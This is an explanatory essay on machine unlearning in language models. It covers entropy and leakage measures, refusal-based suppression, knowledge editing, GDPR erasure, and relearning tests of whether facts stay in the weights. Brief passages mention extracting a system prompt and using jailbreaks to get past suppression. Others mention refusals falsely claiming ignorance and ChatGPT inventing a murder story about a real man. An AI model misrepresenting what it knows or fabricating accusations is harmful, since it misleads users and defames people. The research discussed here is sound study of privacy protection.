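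Taken literally, however, the target is very different from ignorance about a person. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, maximum entropy is 11.5 nats, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely towns. After "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in the town of", a comma would be as likely as "Berlin". A model that was never trained on text about Wattenbach would still give town names a higher probability than a comma, because it has learned from other sentences what follows "the town of". Aiming for random parameters would therefore remove general knowledge of language along with knowledge about the man, at least in sentences about him.

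Later work flattens less. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, introduce a method called PALU, which changes only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase. At those positions it adjusts only the 5,000 tokens that the original model considered most likely, and pulls their logits towards a common value c:

loss = (1/5,000) · Σ (z − c)², with the sum running over those tokens.

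When Zhai and colleagues adjusted only the most likely token, the model's usefulness collapsed, but adjusting 5,000 tokens worked almost as well as adjusting the whole vocabulary. They also found that setting c to match a uniform distribution was "too strict". Setting c to the average of all the model's logits gave a better balance between forgetting and usefulness.

Their comparisons include one of the clearest signs that flattening can overshoot. TOFU's forget-quality score is a p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model differs from a retrained one on the forgotten authors. On Llama-2-7B, an earlier method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary scored 0.0021, so the two models were easy to distinguish. Another score rises towards 1 as the probabilities a model gives to true and false answers become equal. The original model scored 0.51 and the retrained one 0.67, but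 the maximum-entropy model overshot the retrained model's score, reaching 0.76. Its writing had also become much less fluent, so general damage may explain part of the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same method came much closer to the retrained model, with a forget quality of 0.52.

### One answer or a thousand

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. A definition based on uncertainty depends on how probability is spread across the possible answers, and greedy decoding hides most of that. If a model gives Berlin 46% and the correct answer, Rantzau, 45%, greedy decoding always produces "Berlin", and the model is counted as having forgotten. Most deployed chatbots sample their answers instead, and with sampling this model would answer "Rantzau" nearly half the time.

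Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose to put each question to the model many times and work out how often it could be leaking the answer. If S of n sampled answers leak it, then with confidence 1 − α, the true probability of a leak is no higher than

the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S.

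When none of n answers leaks, the upper bound on the probability of a leak simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n), at confidence level 1 − α. At 95% confidence, this bound is just under 3% after 100 clean answers and about 0.3% after 1,024. It never reaches zero, and it applies only to the exact question the tester asked.

They applied this to the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the information was gone. With sampling, the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound depends partly on the number of samples, and would be just over 10% even with 28 samples and no leaks, so the model may not have leaked the answer that often on all of those questions. But it did produce correct answers that the greedy test had missed.

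Scholten and colleagues reduce leaks by lowering the entropy of answers about the forgotten subject, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues do. They reason that once an unlearning method has made the most probable answer harmless, the risk comes from the less probable ones. They add the entropy on the forget set to an existing unlearning loss, so that training concentrates probability on the harmless answer, and slightly raise the entropy on other questions to keep those answers varied. They also switch off sampling when the model is confident enough. Both methods count as unlearning, although for Wattenbach one would aim for the greatest possible uncertainty about the next word and the other for almost none.

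A follow-up, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, objects that good unlearning should keep answers varied while never producing the sensitive one. It also measures how the risk grows when someone keeps asking. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of k. If each answer either leaks the fact, with probability p, or doesn't, then for one question

leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

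A model that names Rantzau only 2% of the time will do so at least once in 64 attempts with a probability of 73%.

On TOFU, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose steeply with k for nearly every method. Adding the entropy penalty to NPO didn't help:

| Model | One answer | Most revealing of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
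| NPO with lowered entropy | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

RULE is their own method. It samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds any that leak to the forget set, and repeats.

The retrained model had never seen the facts, but the best of its 128 answers still scored 0.622, because some facts are easy to guess. A method that scores 0.041 therefore does not behave like a model that never learned them. In another test, a model trained without a certain news story was asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and at least one of its 64 answers was the correct one, 669. For a birthplace, a profession or a gender, zero leakage is a different and stricter test than behaving like a model that never learned the fact. The two tests are nearly the same for a password or an identity number, because a model that never learned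 it would almost never guess it.

The flat model shows how much the two can differ. It names Rantzau in a quarter of its answers, so leak@8 is 90%. But a user who asks eight times and sees four towns come up about equally often has learned nothing about which is right.

### What the user learns

A definition could therefore be about the user's uncertainty instead of the model's. Aslam and colleagues describe information as something in a model that may change a user's credences, or degrees of belief, whether or not it is accurate. They give no formula, but their remark can be formalised with Bayes' rule. Let P(t) be the probability that the user gives to town t before asking. After the model answers a, a user who knows how the model behaves should believe

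P(t | a) = P(a | t) · P(t) / P(a).

Here P(a | t) is the probability that the model would answer a if the true birthplace were t. On this reading, the model has forgotten where Wattenbach was born if P(t | a) = P(t) for every town and every answer. The average effect of an answer is the mutual information between the truth T and the answer A:

I(T; A) = H(T) − H(T | A).

This is how much an answer reduces the user's uncertainty on average. It is zero only if the model's answers don't depend on the truth.

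Suppose the user starts out thinking that the four towns are equally likely, so there are 1.39 nats to learn. Suppose also that the original model would name the true town 94% of the time whichever it was, and each of the others 2% of the time. One answer then provides about 1.1 nats, which is 1.39 minus the model's own entropy of 0.29. An answer from the flat model provides 1.39 minus 1.39, or nothing. In this case, the model's entropy is a perfect guide to what the user can't learn. The subtraction works because the model treats every possible truth in the same way. Other models don't:

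| Model | Rantzau | Berlin | Hamburg | Geneva | Entropy (nats) | Information in one answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Retrained | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Always favours Berlin | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Never gives the true town | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

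The model that always favours Berlin has the same low entropy as the original. If it would favour Berlin no matter where Wattenbach was born, its answers carry no information about his birthplace. But they can still do harm, because a user who trusts the model and doesn't know about the decoy may go from thinking Berlin 25% likely to thinking it 94% likely. Mutual information misses this effect because it describes an ideal user who knows how the model works. Comparing an actual user's beliefs before and after seeing the answers would detect it.

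The model that never gives the true town has the opposite fault. Its entropy of 1.10 nats is higher than the obfuscated model's 1.02, so by that measure it has forgotten more. But if a user knows that the developer has suppressed the right answer and asks 20 times, there is a probability above 99.9% that Berlin, Hamburg and Geneva will all come up, and the user can infer that the missing candidate is the birthplace. This method works when there are few possible answers, as with a multiple-choice question, a month of birth or a yes-or-no question. It is much less effective for open questions, because thousands of towns would be missing from 20 answers.

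Some methods make true answers less likely than they would be if the model had never learned them. Zhai and colleagues compared forgotten examples with similar ones that the model had never seen, and measured how often the forgotten one looked more familiar to the model. It did in every comparison for the original Llama-3.1-8B, in 36% for a retrained model, and in only 14% after PALU. An observer of the PALU model could therefore identify the example the developer had tried to remove about 86% of the time by picking the less familiar one. The observer may then learn that someone asked for a fact such as a birthplace to be forgotten, without learning the fact itself.

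The yes-or-no results from Sun and colleagues also look different if we consider what a user can learn from the answers. Their obfuscated model had the lower entropy, at 0.43 to 0.48 nats, so by their measure it had forgotten less. But it answered "Yes" to everything, so a user could learn nothing from its answers. The flattened model had higher entropy and agreed slightly more often with true statements than with false ones. If it says "Yes" to 78% of true statements and 66% of false ones, a user who was 50% confident in a statement becomes 54% confident after hearing "Yes". The ranking reverses again with multiple-choice questions, where the obfuscated model picked the right option far more often than chance.

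This definition is hard to apply because estimating P(a | t) requires knowing how the model would have answered if the truth had been different. For fictional people, researchers could assign birthplaces at random, train a model on them, apply unlearning, and count how often the model's answers still match the assigned birthplaces. Wattenbach has only one birthplace, and nobody can rerun the training with a different one. For real facts, the test by Wei and colleagues comes closest, but their judge rates the support for a fact it has already been shown, which is easier than finding the fact among all the alternatives.

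### Which uncertainty is appropriate?

Hase describes unlearning as lowering confidence in a claim "to a state of appropriate uncertainty", and lists how to reach that state among the open problems. He treats unlearning as a kind of belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should change their mind. On that view, a model that becomes unsure of one fact must also change other beliefs. Hase asks whether a model that forgets who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020 should also change its answer about how many men have held the office, or about who was deputy prime minister that year. He considers some of these ripple effects desirable but says the choice of which ones is highly subjective.

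Flat answers have this problem even for a single birthplace. Suppose a developer flattens the question about the four towns, giving each a probability of 25%. Rantzau, Berlin and Hamburg are all in present-day Germany, so the probability that Wattenbach was born there should be 75%. But if another training question asks for the country and offers Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Sweden, flattening it gives Germany 25%. The model can't be as uncertain as possible about both the town and the country without contradicting itself. Someone has to decide which question the model should be undecided about, and the same choice comes up for his date of birth, his profession and everything else in his biography.

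## Is it enough that the model does not tell?

A model that declines to discuss Wattenbach can't contradict itself about his town and his country, because it names neither. The fourth candidate definition makes this silence the goal. Let Q be a set of questions about him and S the set of facts that the developer wants to keep from users. The system has forgotten him, in this sense, if

P(the answer to q reveals a fact in S) ≤ τ for every q in Q,

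where τ is a small probability that somebody has to choose. The condition covers the whole system a user deals with, including any software around the model, and requires nothing of the parameters. Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, call this suppression and hold that it can't replace removal. But many people who ask to be forgotten worry mainly about what a chatbot might tell strangers, and for them silence may be enough.

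### How to keep a model quiet

The simplest method is an output filter, a program that checks each answer before it reaches the user and replaces it with an apology if it contains "Wattenbach". It blocks too much, including answers about anyone else with that name and accounts of medieval chronicles that cite his work. It also misses answers that don't contain the name, such as "Rantzau" when a user asks where the author of a certain guide to medieval German sources was born.

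Aslam and colleagues describe a filter of this kind in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Users found that Copilot could generate code nearly identical to existing public code, which led to legal complaints about licences. GitHub added a filter that blocks exact matches instead of retraining the model. A copy with one variable renamed would no longer be an exact match.

A developer can also tell the model to behave as if it had never heard of Wattenbach, by adding a line to the system prompt, the hidden text that chatbots usually receive before the user's first message. This may work even when a question describes him without naming him, because the model can often identify him from the description. But the instruction contains his name, so a user who gets the model to repeat the system prompt learns who is on the list. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, especially if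 a user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to make it ignore its rules.

Anyone who runs the model without the filter or the instruction gets the original answers. Fine-tuning and editing instead build the refusal into the model itself.

### Editing towards an empty answer

Knowledge editing usually replaces one fact with another, for instance when a country elects a new president. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case in which the new answer is empty. Write f₀ for the original model, f for the edited one, X for the questions to be forgotten and ∅ for a reply such as "I don't know". The goal is

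f(x) = ∅ if x is in X

f(x) = f₀(x) if x is not in X.

They contrast this with the usual goal of unlearning, which only requires f(x) to differ from the true answer when x is in X. A model that wrongly gave Berlin as Wattenbach's birthplace would meet the usual goal but not this one.

Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should respond as the base model does to unfamiliar material, and that chat models have generally learned to admit ignorance of such material. But the model that Yuan and colleagues tested, which was trained without certain fictional authors, usually made up facts about them. A model that always refused to answer would therefore have been easy to distinguish from it.

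In their main experiment on real-world knowledge, Li and colleagues tried to remove the answers to 40 of 217 questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, from Llama2-7B-chat. They scored replies from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer appeared in them. The original model scored 0.82. The table shows the methods that left the model usable.

| Method | Listed questions | Reworded questions | Facts to keep |
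|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE are editing methods. AlphaEdit changes the parameters only in directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. WISE and GRACE keep the original parameters and put the new answers in a separate memory, so they are rather like a filter inside the model. Gradient difference raises the loss on the answers to be forgotten and lowers it on those to be kept. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

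AlphaEdit did less well on facts from invented contracts, which the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. It cut the score on facts to be forgotten from 1.0 to 0.05, but also cut the score on facts to be kept from 1.0 to 0.25. DPO did better overall, with 0.18 on facts to be forgotten and 0.86 on facts to be kept.

Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, damaged the model so badly that it could answer almost nothing. Both worked well in a later test with 80 questions, after the researchers merged every five questions into one and gave it a single refusal. Merging works for refusals because "I don't know" can answer all five questions, whereas five corrected facts would need five different answers.

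The definition has a problem with reworded questions. If X contains only the 40 listed questions, a reworded question is outside X, and the second line of the formula requires the model to answer it as before. GRACE would then be the most faithful method, because its score on reworded questions was 0.80, nearly as high as the original model's. Li and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure, since a person who wants a fact kept quiet wants it kept quiet however the question is worded. X must therefore include every question whose answer would reveal the fact, but nobody can list them all.

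A model can also score low without refusing to answer. After AlphaEdit, the model's reply to the question about *Pride and Prejudice* was "204 years ago." So the researchers had the model write a tailored refusal for each question before editing, and asked 20 people to rate the replies from 1 to 5. With tailored refusals, raters scored AlphaEdit's replies higher for both trustworthiness and fit to the question. WISE's replies gained 0.39 points for fit and lost 0.23 for trustworthiness, but still ranked first for trustworthiness.

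One of the tailored replies said that the model had no access to information about the novel's author because it was "not within my knowledge base". Another apologised for being unable to provide information about the book. A model that withholds the information could truthfully give the apology even if it still had the knowledge, but the claim of ignorance is true only if the knowledge has gone. A user can't tell from the reply whether it has, so a high rating for trustworthiness reflects how the reply sounds.

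### What would satisfy Dorian?

Aslam and colleagues distinguish three modes of forgetting:

1. Never knowing X, or knowing it and then forgetting it exactly.
2. Knowing X and then forgetting it, but imperfectly.
3. Knowing X but choosing not to act on it.

Exact unlearning belongs to mode 1, approximate unlearning to mode 2, and filters to mode 3. Training a model to refuse is harder to place because it changes the parameters, as approximate unlearning does, but may leave the fact stored in them.

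To test these modes, they imagine a man called Dorian, whom someone falsely accuses of fraud on anonymous online forums. The allegations don't spread further and the posts later disappear from the web, but a developer has already used them to train a language model. Because Dorian's name is unique, the model links it closely to the allegations, and it repeats them more or less explicitly even when a question about him has nothing to do with fraud. He wants the model to lose this link but still be able to describe him as an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

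A filter on Dorian's name would hide that he is an entrepreneur and a gardener, along with the fraud allegation. A filter on the word "fraud" would miss a remark that people had raised questions about his business. Neither filter would stop the model from acting on the allegation without repeating it. For example, if a lender asks whether to approve Dorian's application, the model could answer "No" because of the forum posts, and a filter for accusations would not block that answer. Mode 3 therefore requires the model not to use the information in its decisions, as well as not to repeat it.

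Approximate unlearning targets the link itself, so it suits the request better. But Aslam and colleagues doubt that current methods can give Dorian the complete removal he probably expects, because traces may remain and their absence is hard to verify.

Dorian's case is unusually well suited to retraining. The posts are the model's only source for the allegations, they contain a unique name, and a developer can delete them without deleting anything true about him. The objection to retraining is its cost, since one man's request could require the developer to train a large model from scratch.

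Aslam and colleagues reply with the ethical principle that a person can only have a duty to do what is possible. Nobody can demand that a friend exactly forget an embarrassing evening, because human memory doesn't allow it. A company can retrain its model, so people may demand more of it. Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and trained version 2.0 from scratch. It did not remove the work of artists who had objected to the copying of their styles. This shows that a company can retrain when it wants to. But Stability AI retrained once, for a whole category of images, which doesn't show that retraining for each person who asks would be reasonable.

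### When holding the information is the wrong

Aslam and colleagues argue that some people could still object even if a filter never failed. They compare the developer to a state that collects detailed records of where its citizens go and gives them compelling assurances that it will never use or share the records. The citizens may reply that the state should not have the records in the first place. Likewise, a person may have a legitimate complaint if a model encodes their personal information without their consent, even if no user ever sees it.

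How far the comparison supports this depends on why the records are objectionable. One worry is that a later government might break the promise and disclose or use them, which silence would address if it were reliable enough. But a filter can't address the objection that keeping the records wrongs the citizens whatever happens next.

Reliable silence may therefore be enough for harms that come only from disclosure. A woman who doesn't want strangers to get her telephone number from a chatbot is safe as long as the chatbot never gives it out. Dorian's complaint is mostly of this kind, because the allegation hurts him when somebody reads it or relies on it. But silence doesn't resolve the complaint of someone whose medical file a company has copied without consent. Aslam and colleagues allow for such differences, suggesting that regulators might demand something close to mode 1 for sensitive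 personal data and allow mode 3 for certain types of public information.

However, the filter is hard to keep reliable. The developer must keep it working in every later product built on the model, and the protection ends if someone steals or publishes the parameters. A model retrained without the data doesn't need this continuing protection.

### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal that a developer has listed a name for suppression. Suppose that one name in 1,000 is on the list and that the system always refuses to discuss listed names. If it also refuses half the time for other people, a refusal raises the probability that a name is listed from 0.1% to only 0.2%. If it refuses for just 1% of other people, the probability rises to about 9%. If it has a special refusal message that appears only for listed names, seeing that message once confirms that the name is listed.

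The user doesn't learn the hidden fact this way, but does learn that the developer singled out the name, probably because someone complained. This could harm Dorian, because a customer who gets ordinary answers about other local entrepreneurs but a refusal about him may conclude that there is something to hide.

To avoid this, the system has to answer questions about listed people the way it answers questions about people it knows nothing about. This is feasible for Wattenbach, whom few models know well, but not for Jane Austen, because any ordinary chatbot would name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. If the model usually makes things up about people it doesn't know, imitating that behaviour would hide the fact that Dorian is on the list, but it would also mean inventing a biography for him.

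### What the law counts as erased

European law offers a definition from outside machine learning. Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), entitles people to have a company erase personal data about them "without undue delay". The regulation covers only living people, so Wattenbach could not rely on it. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions to this right, including processing necessary for freedom of expression, historical research or legal claims.

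Article 17 does not specify how to erase data from a neural network. Whether it requires erasing anything from a trained model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. If it does not, there is nothing in the model to erase, although the developer may still hold the training texts.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, addressed that question in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that every trained model is anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and someone may be able to extract it. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

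- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. Relevant factors include cost, time, the available technology, and who has access to the model. A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one anyone can download. The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant", and the mathematics doesn't give one for an acceptable ε either.

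The EDPB's test concerns what people could realistically get out of the model, whereas retraining removes the influence of certain texts. A model could pass even though the texts still influence its parameters, provided nobody can recover personal data from them by reasonable means. A model retrained without the texts about Dorian would still fail as a whole if users could extract somebody else's personal data. A model that passes may also fail later if a new attack makes extraction practical, but better technology can't undo retraining.

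Withholding personal data from answers is also not enough to pass the test. The opinion states that the assessment should consider direct access to the model. It adds that measures aimed at outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through questions without reducing the risk of direct extraction. If a model withstands known attacks in testing, that counts only as evidence that it resists those attacks.

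The EDPB designed its test for whole models, but one can ask how the same standard would apply to the allegations against Dorian:

| What the developer does | Does it match retraining? | Would it pass the EDPB's standard for this allegation? | Is the system silent about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains without the forum posts | Yes | Yes, if no other text repeats the allegation | Yes, unless the model invents something similar |
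| Adds a filter and publishes the parameters | No | Probably not, since anyone can run the model without the filter | Only in the developer's own service |
| Adds a filter and keeps the parameters private | No | Depends on who has access and what they could do | Yes, if the filter works |
| Alters the parameters so that no known attack recovers it | Not proven | Possibly, until a better attack appears | Yes, against the questions tried |

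Elsewhere, the opinion lists voluntary safeguards that may help a company justify its use of personal data when it relies on its own legitimate interests. A company could let people report personal data that a model has memorised, and then assess unlearning techniques in response. It could also use output filters, or later training that attempts to "remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB doesn't rank removal above suppression in this list, but using either doesn't mean that the model has been found to be anonymous.

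### What people have asked for and received

Unlike the imaginary Dorian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a real man from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons. He had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025.

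The complaint relies not on Article 17 but on Article 5(1)(d), which requires a company to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate and to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the processing of his data and suggested a fine.

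None of the modes of forgetting fits this request well. Dorian's accusers wrote posts that a developer could delete, but nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone published the story about Holmen. If ChatGPT made it up from general patterns in crime reporting, there is no forget set, and a retrained model might invent something just as bad. The most direct way to make a model accurate about him would be to teach it more about his life, which is the opposite of forgetting, although a refusal would at least contain no falsehood.

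noyb does not accept silence as a remedy, though. According to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, the group says OpenAI had previously told it that the company could "block" data on certain prompts but could not correct or erase it. A lawyer for noyb, Kleanthi Sardeli, objected that companies can't just hide false information from users while still processing it internally. Her objection is the same as the one about state records. It has most force when the false claim is stored in the model, as in Dorian's case, and less when the model makes the claim up while answering.

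ChatGPT's answer changed because OpenAI had updated the product. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improved its accuracy. noyb accepts that the new version may be less likely to repeat the story, but points out that the original conversation still exists. Search can correct an answer by adding text to the prompt, without removing anything from the parameters. Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint in October 2026, almost 19 months after noyb filed it.

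Canada's privacy commissioners obtained changes from OpenAI in 2026, though not for one named person. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that they found the company had trained its models on personal information without adequate safeguards or consent, and that users had no way to access, correct or delete it. OpenAI has retired the earlier models that broke the rules. It now uses a tool to mask details such as names and telephone numbers in training data, which is a step towards models that never learn them.

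OpenAI also agreed to test its protections for minors who are related to public figures but are not public figures themselves. The tests should ensure that its models refuse to give these minors' names or dates of birth. This part of the remedy requires only refusal, but it covers a whole category of people. If the models refuse in every such case, a refusal doesn't show that any particular family asked for one.

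## Is the knowledge removed or only harder to reach?

A model that refuses to say where Wattenbach was born may still have the answer in its parameters. Under the fifth candidate definition, the model has forgotten him only if the answer is no longer there. Removing the answer would protect him even after someone published the model's files. But this definition is the hardest to test, because a tester has to show that something is absent from billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly.

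### If the truth had been different

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a thought experiment. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949, the training texts would have given that year, and training would have produced slightly different parameters. Once a method has removed the fact, no trace of that difference should remain. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the parameters after training and U(θ) for the parameters after unlearning. The method has fully removed the information if and only if

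I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

I is mutual information, which earlier measured what a user can learn from a model's answers and here measures what anyone could learn from its parameters. As with strong and weak unlearning, the implication runs only one way. If the parameters contain no information about Y, the answers can't either, but the parameters may still contain information about Y that the answers don't reveal.

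Suppose Wattenbach was born in either 1819 or 1820, with equal probability, and an unlearning method makes the model always give the wrong year. The true year is 1819, so the model answers 1820, but it would have answered 1819 if the true year were 1820. Anyone who knows the method can work out the right year, so the mutual information between the model's answer and the true year is at its maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that answers 1820 whatever the true year is could pass a test based on mutual information, as long as its parameters hold no other trace of the true year.

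Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. The named person's exact birth year therefore fits the definition better than his birthplace, because his name already suggests Germany. Retraining meets the definition only if none of the remaining texts depends on the answer, and a single letter that mentions his age could violate that condition.

### Relearning some facts to test the others

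Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so Deeb and Roger estimate whether the information is still there.

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and *Pac-Man* came out in 1980.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They divide the facts into two groups and fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers to one group.
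4. They test the model on the other group.

Training a model on the release date of *Pac-Man* can't teach it when Juan Carlos became king. If the model can give the date of his accession again after this training, the date must have stayed in its parameters through the unlearning.

The result would mean much less if they had retrained the model on the facts they tested. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. In those cases, a correct answer may come from the test itself.

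Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. The first contained the years of major twentieth-century events. The second came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which they sorted into categories with little in common. The third came from WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, with near-duplicates removed. In each test, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, to avoid measuring only whether the model had unlearned a particular format.

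They tried three unlearning methods, one of which was gradient difference. Another, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, when a text concerns the forgotten subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers as if they were true. For the main results, they used only settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on other knowledge. Their measure was

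recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the group left out of the retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was above 88% with all three methods.

Guessing inflates this figure, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Suppose the original model scores 80%. A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 70.4%, but guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 31%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model recovers about 83% of what the original had, so the methods had mainly made the facts harder to reach.

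Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the dates.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birth years of invented people by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they made the model unlearn some of the birth years by adjusting only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birth years and was 82% on those of other invented people. Retraining quickly brought the forgotten ones back to 83%. The test can therefore expose hidden facts even when a model has been trained to suppress them for some people and not others.

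Failing to recover a fact is less conclusive than recovering one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model. Retraining on some facts might then leave the others hidden, and someone running the test might wrongly conclude that the method had removed them.

The test is also awkward to apply to one person, because a model may know only a few unrelated facts about him. Wattenbach's birthplace, region and nationality, for example, each help someone guess the others. It would be easier to unlearn a hundred historians at once, retrain the model on facts about 80 of them and ask it about the other 20. This would show whether the method tends to remove knowledge or hide it, but the method might behave differently when used on only one person.

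### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

The study's fourth dataset contained invented names with random birth years, such as Aidan Li, born in 1965. No model could have learned these in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger added them by fine-tuning. In an early version of the paper, retraining recovered these facts too. An ICLR reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and a few names did appear more than once with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU.

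A rate below 35% may mean that the models recovered nothing, because a model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model was close to perfect, the unlearned models did about as well as that model, so two simple methods may have removed the information in this case.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possible explanation is that a random birthday has no connection to anything else, so relearning one does nothing to bring back another. But the years of historical events are nearly as unconnected, and those did come back. One fine-tuned dataset is not enough to settle the question. The result does suggest that tests on invented people, such as the fictional authors in TOFU, may make a method look more thorough than it would be on Wattenbach, whom models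 learned about in pretraining.

### One brake for many facts

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and adds an *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses that knowledge in certain contexts. If one inhibitor acts on all the forgotten facts, training on some of them disables it for the rest, which would explain why relearning the date of a video game can bring back the date of a coronation.

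Under this hypothesis, if a developer could create several inhibitors that act on different facts, relearning some facts should release fewer of the others. Qian and colleagues tried to create separate inhibitors by unlearning in stages. With two groups of facts, A and B, they first trained the model to unlearn A but keep B, which should create an inhibitor for A alone. Then they trained it to unlearn both. Relearning B should remove any inhibitor that acts on B but leave the one that acts only on A.

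The first test of layered unlearning used a simple classifier that sorts points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, the classifier's accuracy on group A was 0.02, and relearning group B raised it to 0.93. After layered unlearning, relearning B raised it only to 0.30. This protection worked in only one direction, since relearning A still raised accuracy on B to 0.96. In a tiny language model with a vocabulary of three tokens, the protection worked in both directions. Relearning either group raised accuracy on the other from about 0.33 to 0.77 after ordinary unlearning, but only to 0.52 after layered unlearning.

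A similar pattern appeared in Zephyr-7B, a full-sized language model, with three groups of facts. When the researchers combined layering with RMU, relearning the middle group brought back the last group but not the first. Layering also helped with a simplified version of NPO, but less.

These results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is mostly indirect because the researchers infer the inhibitors from which facts come back. Similarity between the groups may also explain part of the recovery. On the plane, relearning spread much less when the researchers kept the groups further apart, whichever unlearning method they used. In Zephyr, a stronger form of relearning overcame some of the protection.

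If the hypothesis is right, layered unlearning makes relearning less effective by adding more barriers, without removing the knowledge from the parameters. That would also expose a weakness in Deeb and Roger's test, because a model could do well on it while still containing everything it was supposed to forget.

### Training a fresh model on the answers

A developer who can suppress knowledge but not remove it could train a new model by *distillation*, in which a model with random initial parameters learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one. If the existing model has undergone unlearning, the new model learns from its outputs and doesn't inherit any suppressed knowledge that remains in the existing model's parameters.

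A general result in information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this precise. Provided that the texts used as prompts don't themselves depend on Y,

I(new model; Y) ≤ I(outputs of the unlearned model; Y).

Suppose the unlearned model gives 1819 and 1820 equal probability as Wattenbach's birth year, and would do so whichever was true. If its other outputs are equally uninformative, a new model distilled from it can't learn the year from those outputs, even if the unlearned model's parameters still contain it. Distillation would then turn suppression into removal. But if the unlearned model gives 1819 a probability of 51% only because that is the true year, the new model can learn this slight preference too. Distillation also fails to remove the year if the unlearned model always gives the wrong one of two possible years, because the wrong answer reveals the right one.

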